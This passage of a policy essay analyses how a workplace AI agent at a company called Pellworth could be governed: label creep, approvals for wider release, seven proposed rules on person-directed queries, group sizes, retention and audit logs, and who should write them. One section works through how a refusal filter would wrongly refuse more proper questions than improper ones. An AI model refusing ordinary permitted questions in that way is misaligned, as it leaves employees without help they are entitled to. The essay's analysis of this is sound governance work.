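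Language models make the problem worse because software can't reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, designers currently have to assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model read. If Pellworth's agent opens the payroll file to answer one question and then writes a note about the testing tool in the same session, only people with access to payroll can read the note.

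In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a company can reduce label creep by dividing work among several agents. Most of their experiments used 1,000 invented tasks, each with 20 steps that could depend on one another. They marked some steps as sensitive and measured the share of all steps that introduced a sensitive label or took place under one.

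Using more agents lowered this share, because each agent saw less. Giving the sensitive steps to particular agents lowered it further. Letting agents communicate directly also helped, because a message that passes through a third agent leaves its label there. But if every agent can contact every other, a company has ten connections to monitor with five agents and 190 with 20. Even with an ideal set of connections, some label creep remained, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent it. The results don't show how much useful work a company would lose, because the simulation used no language model or real office work, and a sensitive label doesn't always block a step.

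Pellworth could apply the easiest part of this by having a separate agent handle payroll and personnel questions. The 400 people who read notes about the testing tool could then still read them.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to keep labels from spreading. The agent starts a temporary copy of itself, which reads the restricted record and can return only a value from a fixed set. In the sick-leave case, the copy would read the employee's message and return "away" or "available" for each week, so the main agent would never see the diagnosis. But the returned value still carries the message's label, so the agent can't give it to the team leaders until someone approves.

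### Approving wider release

Computer security researchers call such an approval declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026) mentions a way of classifying release rules by what information they cover, who may release it, where and when. In the sick-leave case, the manager might release the dates of absence to the team leaders' channel for this month's planning.

In APPA, an approval covers one exact action and leaves the label unchanged. If the manager approves sending "away until the 14th" to the team leaders, the agent can't use that approval to tell the whole company or to add the reason. *Agent libOS* also ties each release to a particular recipient, text and set of source versions, so an edited message needs a new approval.

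The approval can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model. People give the most reliable approvals when requests are rare, but Kravchenko and colleagues warn of approval fatigue when requests are frequent. A manager who gets 30 requests a day will soon accept them without reading them. Pellworth could have a fixed rule approve routine releases, such as dates of absence, as long as the agent enters them in a form with only date fields. Software can check a date field much more easily than it can check a sentence for hints of an illness.

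APPA kept 64.2% to 91% utility, depending on the test. These figures give only a rough idea of how much work gets done under these rules, because the tests were largely about resisting deliberate attacks, not colleagues asking each other ordinary questions.

Someone who can read a note isn't always the right person to approve sharing it. The four managers with access to the note about the late release could reasonably approve a summary of the technical causes. If the note also mentions the designer's quarrel with the engineer, those two should decide whether anyone else reads about it.

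With single-use approvals, someone would have to approve the same information again for each person who needs it. The head of purchasing could instead read the agent's restricted note on the supplier once, cut it to two sentences about late deliveries, and save those as a new record for the whole company. Employees who ask later would get the reason from that record, and the original thread could stay closed.

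## Seven proposed rules, tested on five cases

The head of purchasing can decide what the whole company may know about one supplier, but nobody can make that decision thread by thread for an entire archive, so Pellworth needs general rules. Hospitals, courts and some employers already use parts of the seven rules proposed below, but no company has tested all seven together.

1. The agent gives an answer only if everyone who will read it could open every record behind it. Neither borrowed access nor an agent identity checks the readers, so a diagnosis sent to one manager can end up in front of a whole channel.
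2. A note that the agent writes keeps the limits of its sources, even if those limits change later. Claude Tag's workspace notes, by contrast, stay available to everyone after the channel they came from becomes private.
3. The agent refuses person-directed queries, except when people ask about themselves. Bernstein's factory operators hid good methods from managers who could watch them, and engineers may stop asking for help in the open if it can count against them.
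4. Searches for discipline and investigations take a separate route. A named person other than the employee's manager approves each search, for a stated reason and a limited time, and the employee hears about it afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights asks about an employer's reasons and safeguards, and a manager who types a question into a chat box has usually recorded neither.
5. The agent answers questions about groups only if they have at least six members, and only if nobody can subtract an earlier answer to expose fewer. Two harmless averages were enough to reveal a new engineer's salary.
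6. Casual conversation leaves the agent's index after 90 days, along with any notes based on it. The designer and the engineer quarrelled on the record and made up at lunch.
7. People can see when the agent retrieved their words and for what kind of purpose. The engineer can explain an old message only if she knows that someone has used it.

Someone with authority over a fact can still approve sharing it with more people. For example, the sick employee's manager might approve sharing the dates of absence.

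Ordinary software can enforce the first two rules. But a gate like the one Thornton and colleagues built doesn't check the question or any earlier requests, so it can't detect questions about the engineer's performance, or notice that today's average covers one more person than yesterday's. Pellworth would need a model that classifies questions to refuse person-directed queries, and a log of earlier answers to enforce the rule about groups.

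### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | What the rules block | What still passes | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The manager's search for material about the engineer | Her own search for her finished work, which she can give him | He can still search the open channel by hand |
| Redundancy | Nothing | The plan, including the line about the employee's job | He still learns of his redundancy from the agent |
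| Sick leave | The diagnosis, in any summary that other team leaders will read | The dates of absence, once the manager approves them | The manager can still paste the diagnosis into a message |
| Departure | The statement that she is probably resigning, if the agent recognizes it as a conclusion about her | Advice to confirm next year's dates with the whole team | The agent may miss the problem or leave a hint |
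| Pay talk | The list of people who discussed pay | A comparison of salaries for similar jobs by someone with access to payroll | If the channel is open, the manager can read it himself |

None of the seven rules would stop the agent from using the restructuring plan in the redundancy case. Everyone at Pellworth could open the folder, the employee asked about his own goals, and the plan isn't casual conversation. The director would see in the log that the agent had used his plan, and he could restrict the folder before a second person found it. But the first person would already know about the plan, so Pellworth still has to correct its permissions before it connects the agent.

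In the departure case, every reader could open all three sources, and the planner's question about availability doesn't name anyone. The rule against person-directed queries therefore has to cover answers as well as questions, so that the agent never states a conclusion about a colleague's health or plans that no record contains. This only works if the model detects that it has drawn such a conclusion. A cap on how many records about one person the agent may combine would be easier to enforce, but three records were enough to infer the departure, and a cap of two would stop the agent from following most conversations.

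The sick-leave verdict depends on the agent knowing who will read the summary. If the manager asks for it privately, he is the only reader, so the rules allow the diagnosis, and he may forward the text without rereading it. The agent could mark that line as coming from a direct message or, better, leave the diagnosis out. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that work across several applications, traces leaks to agents including more than the task calls for. None of the seven rules addresses this when all the readers have permission.

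### Questions about people

A dispute at The New York Times concerns the kind of search that Pellworth's manager made. In May 2026 the newspaper's Tech Guild, a union of about 700 engineers, designers and other staff, filed two grievances over AI tools that it says management uses to monitor performance. One of the tools, Glean, searches the company's wikis, documents and emails much as Pellworth's agent does. Sato (2026) reports in *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times* that Benjamin Harnett, who chairs the guild's committee on generative AI, fears a manager could ask Glean about his performance and get an answer drawn from his drafts and comments.

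The guild also suspects that managers have used Glean to write disciplinary notices, though its evidence is their style and format. The company rejects the guild's account. According to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), the union had asked three times since March how the company was using AI but had not received the information. The company told Sato that it would respond in due course.

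Some employers have already agreed to limit this kind of use. Thalia Theater's *Betriebsvereinbarung zur Pilotierung von Microsoft M365* (2025), an agreement between a Hamburg theatre and its works council, forbids using data in Microsoft's office software to check on performance or behaviour, apart from listed exceptions. It also keeps staff off Viva Insights, which analyses people's working patterns. Copilot isn't among the allowed applications, so the agreement is a precedent for banning such checks but not for running an agent under a ban.

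FORBA's *Betriebsvereinbarung über die Einführung und Anwendung von Microsoft 365* (2026), a template from an Austrian research institute, mentions Copilot. It allows an employer to analyse an individual's data only if the agreement lists that analysis or the works council consents to the particular case. Unless the two sides expressly agree otherwise, the employer may not use software to assess or predict anyone's performance, health or reliability.

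These agreements bind managers, but a manager could still type the question. Vendors can design the product to refuse some of these questions. Microsoft's German works council objected that Copilot might, if asked, summarize and rank employees' performance in a meeting. Microsoft (2024) says its engineers worked with the council on ways to address this.

A filter that refuses these questions may also stop people from finding out who knows a subject, which is its most serious drawback. "Who knows about tidal timetables?" is one of the most useful things a new employee can ask, and Leonardi's experiment suggests that open messages help people find out. But software can't use grammar to separate that question from "Who has been discussing pay?", because both ask for the people connected with a topic.

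Pellworth could separate them by topic and source instead. The agent would name people based on what they wrote for others to use, such as finished documents and answers to colleagues' questions. It would never name people for a short list of topics, including health, pay, union activity and complaints. Anthropic restricts a similar list in its smart reports. An employee who is learning a subject, and so asks more questions about it than she answers, wouldn't appear as an expert, which is probably what everyone wants.

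Errors will still be common. As an invented example, suppose staff ask 2,000 questions a day and 1% of them are person-directed. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest would make 18 correct refusals and about 40 wrong ones. When improper questions are this rare, even a good filter will refuse more proper questions than improper ones. The agent should therefore explain why it refused and let the person rephrase. The explanation could also help someone determined to get around the filter, but most people asking in good faith would heed it.

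The exception for questions about oneself restores much of the information that the ban would remove from the promotion case. The engineer can ask the agent for everything she finished this year and give her manager the result. She will leave out her failures, as people do in their own reviews, but he can still judge her work directly. He could also pressure her to run the search he isn't allowed to run, so the ban would have to cover that too.

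### A separate route for investigations

If an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital at night, a doctor who isn't assigned to that patient may have to read a record that the hospital's access rules would normally block. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual solution, called break-the-glass access. A clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a reason. The software logs the access, and someone reviews it later.

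The exception can become the usual way to get access. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. About 12,300 people, or 45% of users, had done so. These figures are several years old, but they show how later review can fail. At five minutes each, checking 50,000 exceptions would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

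Pellworth can avoid this because a disciplinary case is rarely an emergency, so there is time for someone other than the person who wants the material to approve the search first. Comparable limits apply in American lawsuits during discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange documents. Federal rules confine discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and the lawyers often agree on whose files to search, for which dates and with which terms. If the engineer complained that a colleague had bullied her in March, an approved search could cover only the messages between the two of them from February to April.

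In *How AI will fundamentally reshape work in labor relations* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis similarly advises employers to define who approves sensitive uses of AI and to document the analyses. At Pellworth, the head of personnel and an elected employee could approve searches together. Neither should approve a search about themselves, so each needs a substitute.

A route like this is worth little if a manager can skip it and still use what he finds. Under FORBA's template, an employer that gathers data on someone's performance or behaviour outside the agreed procedure can't use it in a personnel decision unless the data has criminal significance. An employer might object that a bully could keep his job because his manager didn't fill in a form. That is a real drawback, and Pellworth could reduce it by letting the approvers order a fresh search when there are other grounds for one.

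Telling the employee about the search afterwards could expose whoever complained. The notice can leave out the complainant's name, and the approvers can postpone it while witnesses are still talking. But they should set a deadline for the notice when they approve the search, because otherwise it could easily be postponed indefinitely.

### Groups of six

The minimum of six comes from FORBA's template, which bars usage figures for smaller groups and cites a recommendation by the Austrian data protection authority. That minimum would have blocked the first of the two averages that exposed the newcomer's salary, but when a team grows from six to seven, both averages are allowed and together reveal the new member's salary.

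A check against subtraction compares each new group with the earlier ones and refuses to answer if they differ by fewer than six people. Even this can fail. Suppose a department consists of two teams of six and a department head, 13 people in all, and a manager asks for the total pay of the department and of each team. The department differs from either team by seven people, and the two teams have no members in common, so every comparison passes. The head's salary is then

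department total − first team's total − second team's total.

Checking every combination of earlier answers quickly becomes impractical. It is safer to publish figures at set times for a fixed list of groups that don't overlap, and to leave newcomers out until at least six have joined. Managers could no longer ask about any group they liked, but that is probably a small loss when the questions are about pay and morale.

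Group size doesn't protect people when everyone in the group gives the same answer. If the agent reports that all six testers have complained about their workload, the manager learns that each of them has complained. Some questions are improper however large the group is. Morgan Lewis describes tools that search employer-owned chat for trends in morale and for the places where discontent is concentrated, and warns that without safeguards such projects can create legal exposure. A manager who learned that people in Pellworth's New York office were talking a lot about pay would have little need to know which of them were doing so.

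### Letting conversation expire

Ninety days is long by some standards. GDD's *KI-gestützte Transkription von Videokonferenzen* (2026), a template from a German data protection association, requires companies to delete meeting transcripts after two weeks unless someone has moved them into the company's document system as official minutes. A person has to check the text before it becomes minutes, and nobody may hold an employee to a remark that appears only in an unchecked transcript. Participants can demand the removal of their own words. The template bans transcription altogether in works council meetings, personnel interviews and conversations about health.

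At Pellworth, a strict 90-day limit would hide the two-year-old thread about the supplier, unless someone had already saved the reason as a company record. The company could instead apply the limit only to social channels, direct messages and transcripts, and keep project channels in the index for several years. The agent would still find some old quarrels in the project threads, but that seems acceptable because the same channels contain most of what newcomers need.

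Short deadlines also give people a reason to keep private copies. GDD's template bans these "shadow archives", but the ban is hard to enforce against someone who has pasted a transcript into a personal document.

### Seeing who has looked

Health systems already keep the kind of log that would let people see when the agent had used their words. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* describes a standard audit trail that shows which users opened a given patient's record. That trail is for administrators, but Estonia lets patients look up online who has viewed their health data.

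EU law gives employees and customers part of this. In *J.M. v Pankki S* (2023), a bank employee who was also a customer asked who had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes, but generally not to the names of staff who acted on the bank's instructions.

The same audit trail also shows which records a given user opened, so a log that protects the people in the records can be used to monitor the people who search them. *An examination of large-scale electronic health records implementation in Primary Healthcare Centers*, a study of Saudi clinics, reports that the health ministry wanted clinic directors to be able to detect misuse of the system. An official explained that each director therefore "knows exactly what each employee does", including how many orders they had entered and how many patients they had served. At Pellworth, the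 log would record each question about sick leave, notice periods or the harassment procedure, and who asked it.

Pellworth could follow the court and show people the date and purpose of a search but not who made it. If someone disputed a search, the people who approve investigations could look up the name. The company could also delete entries after a few months and not use the log in appraisals. FORBA's template limits activity logs to listed purposes, such as security and troubleshooting, and gives the works council the right to inspect them. Without that right, only the employer could read the logs, and employees would have little reason to trust its promises about them.

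A complete log would also be useless to most employees because it would be too long to read. If each of 2,000 questions a day draws on messages by ten people, the software makes 20,000 entries a day, or 50 for each of Pellworth's 400 employees. People could instead get a monthly total, with a separate notice whenever the agent used their words to answer a question about them. The stated purpose will also sometimes be wrong.

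### Unapproved tools and hidden misconduct

If the agent refuses to answer an employee's question, the employee can paste the thread into a chatbot on a private account, where none of the seven rules applies. Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* infers from the Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT that employee representatives may have no say there either.

Bans can keep some of these tools, such as meeting bots, out of calls, but they can't stop a person from copying a paragraph. GDD's template forbids unapproved meeting bots, requires the organizer to check the participant list and remove any bots, and keeps unknown participants in a waiting room.

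The better defence is an approved agent that answers nearly everything people properly ask. Anthropic reports that, in its own use of Claude Tag, each connected system makes the others more useful, and the teams that get the most from it grant generous access from the start. Anthropic sells the product, but its point about combining sources is plausible. It counts against the check on readers, which left only three of ten records usable in the example of the five-person channel.

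Pellworth could soften the check by having the agent follow each private answer with a shorter version that everyone in the channel may read. Anthropic also plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. If each approval covers one fact and one audience, people whom label creep would otherwise exclude can read the approved notes.

The rules could also protect people who have done something wrong. Suppose three employees have each told a friend in a direct message that the same director frightens them, and none of them knows that the others feel the same way. An agent that could search everything might connect the messages, but under these rules nobody can ask it to, and after 90 days the messages leave its index.

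The separate route is a partial answer if employees and their representatives, not only managers, can request a search, and if approvers must explain refusals in writing. The messages would still be in the closed archive. But someone has to suspect the director first, and the approvers work for the company he helps run. Searching everyone's private messages for such patterns would catch some bullies, but it would also mean reading everything employees had told each other in confidence and acting on many false alarms. Having someone to complain to in confidence would help these three employees more than a better search, because they could decide for themselves what to report.

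### Who should write the rules

According to Thornton and colleagues, the authority that writes the policy could be a person, an organization or a law. Management is the obvious choice because it is answerable for the company, knows what the agent is for, and can change a setting quickly. But in the promotion and pay-talk cases, management would then be deciding whether to permit searches that it would gain from.

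It makes sense to let a team tighten the company's rules for its own channels but not loosen them. Teams know their own norms best. Pellworth's engineers, for example, are the best judges of whether requests for help may count in a review. But a team can't govern the whole archive. ADVANT Beiten's *Zuständigkeit des Gesamtbetriebsrats bei unternehmenseinheitlicher Nutzung von Microsoft* reports a ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court that centrally administered Office 365 needs rules covering every site, because its administrators could monitor staff at all of them. A team also includes its manager, whom the others may not want to contradict.

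Works councils and unions can say what individual employees might not dare to. According to Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025), Deutsche Telekom's works council negotiated which criteria AI may use in personnel management and ensured that people make the final decision. Microsoft's works councils in Germany and France first agreed to tolerate Copilot under restrictions while they examined it. In France, a committee that included council members tested new tools and met weekly, and the councils approved further deployment in February 2024.

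Employers worry about being stuck with a bad agreement. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) warns that one can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold, and recommends writing agreements for categories of use because tools get replaced. FORBA's template runs for 12 months at a time and has a joint working group that meets at least twice a year. This seems wise because AI agents change so often.

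Employee representatives also have limited reach. A German works council can block monitoring software, but Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* explains that it has no enforceable right to shape data protection terms as such. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a survey of European trade unions in which only 20% had an agreement that covered AI, though 42% were discussing it in some form. In the United States, the journalists' union NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts that mention AI, and it used arbitration to get AI reporting tools removed at Politico. Allwork.Space's *Union contracts emerge as one of workers' strongest AI protections* (2026) points out that most American workers have no union contract.

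Regulators can set rules for everyone but know little about any one office, so they are best at setting minimums and making employers negotiate. In a case described by the law firm CMS, an Austrian employer used a personnel tool to collect feedback on supervisors and show it to managers. The company had a general works agreement on employee data, but it didn't cover this tool. After one employee complained, the data protection authority banned the tool until the company had a valid agreement for it. The authority had to decide only that the employer couldn't write the feedback rules alone, not what those rules should be.

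That division of work would suit Pellworth. The law sets the minimum, management and elected representatives write the company's rules together, and each team can add stricter ones. The Hamburg office already has a works council for this. If the New York office has no union, its staff could elect a few people to do the same job, starting from the results of an anonymous survey. If most engineers said that requests for help shouldn't count in promotion reviews and management disagreed, management would have to explain why in writing before the next engineer asked for help.
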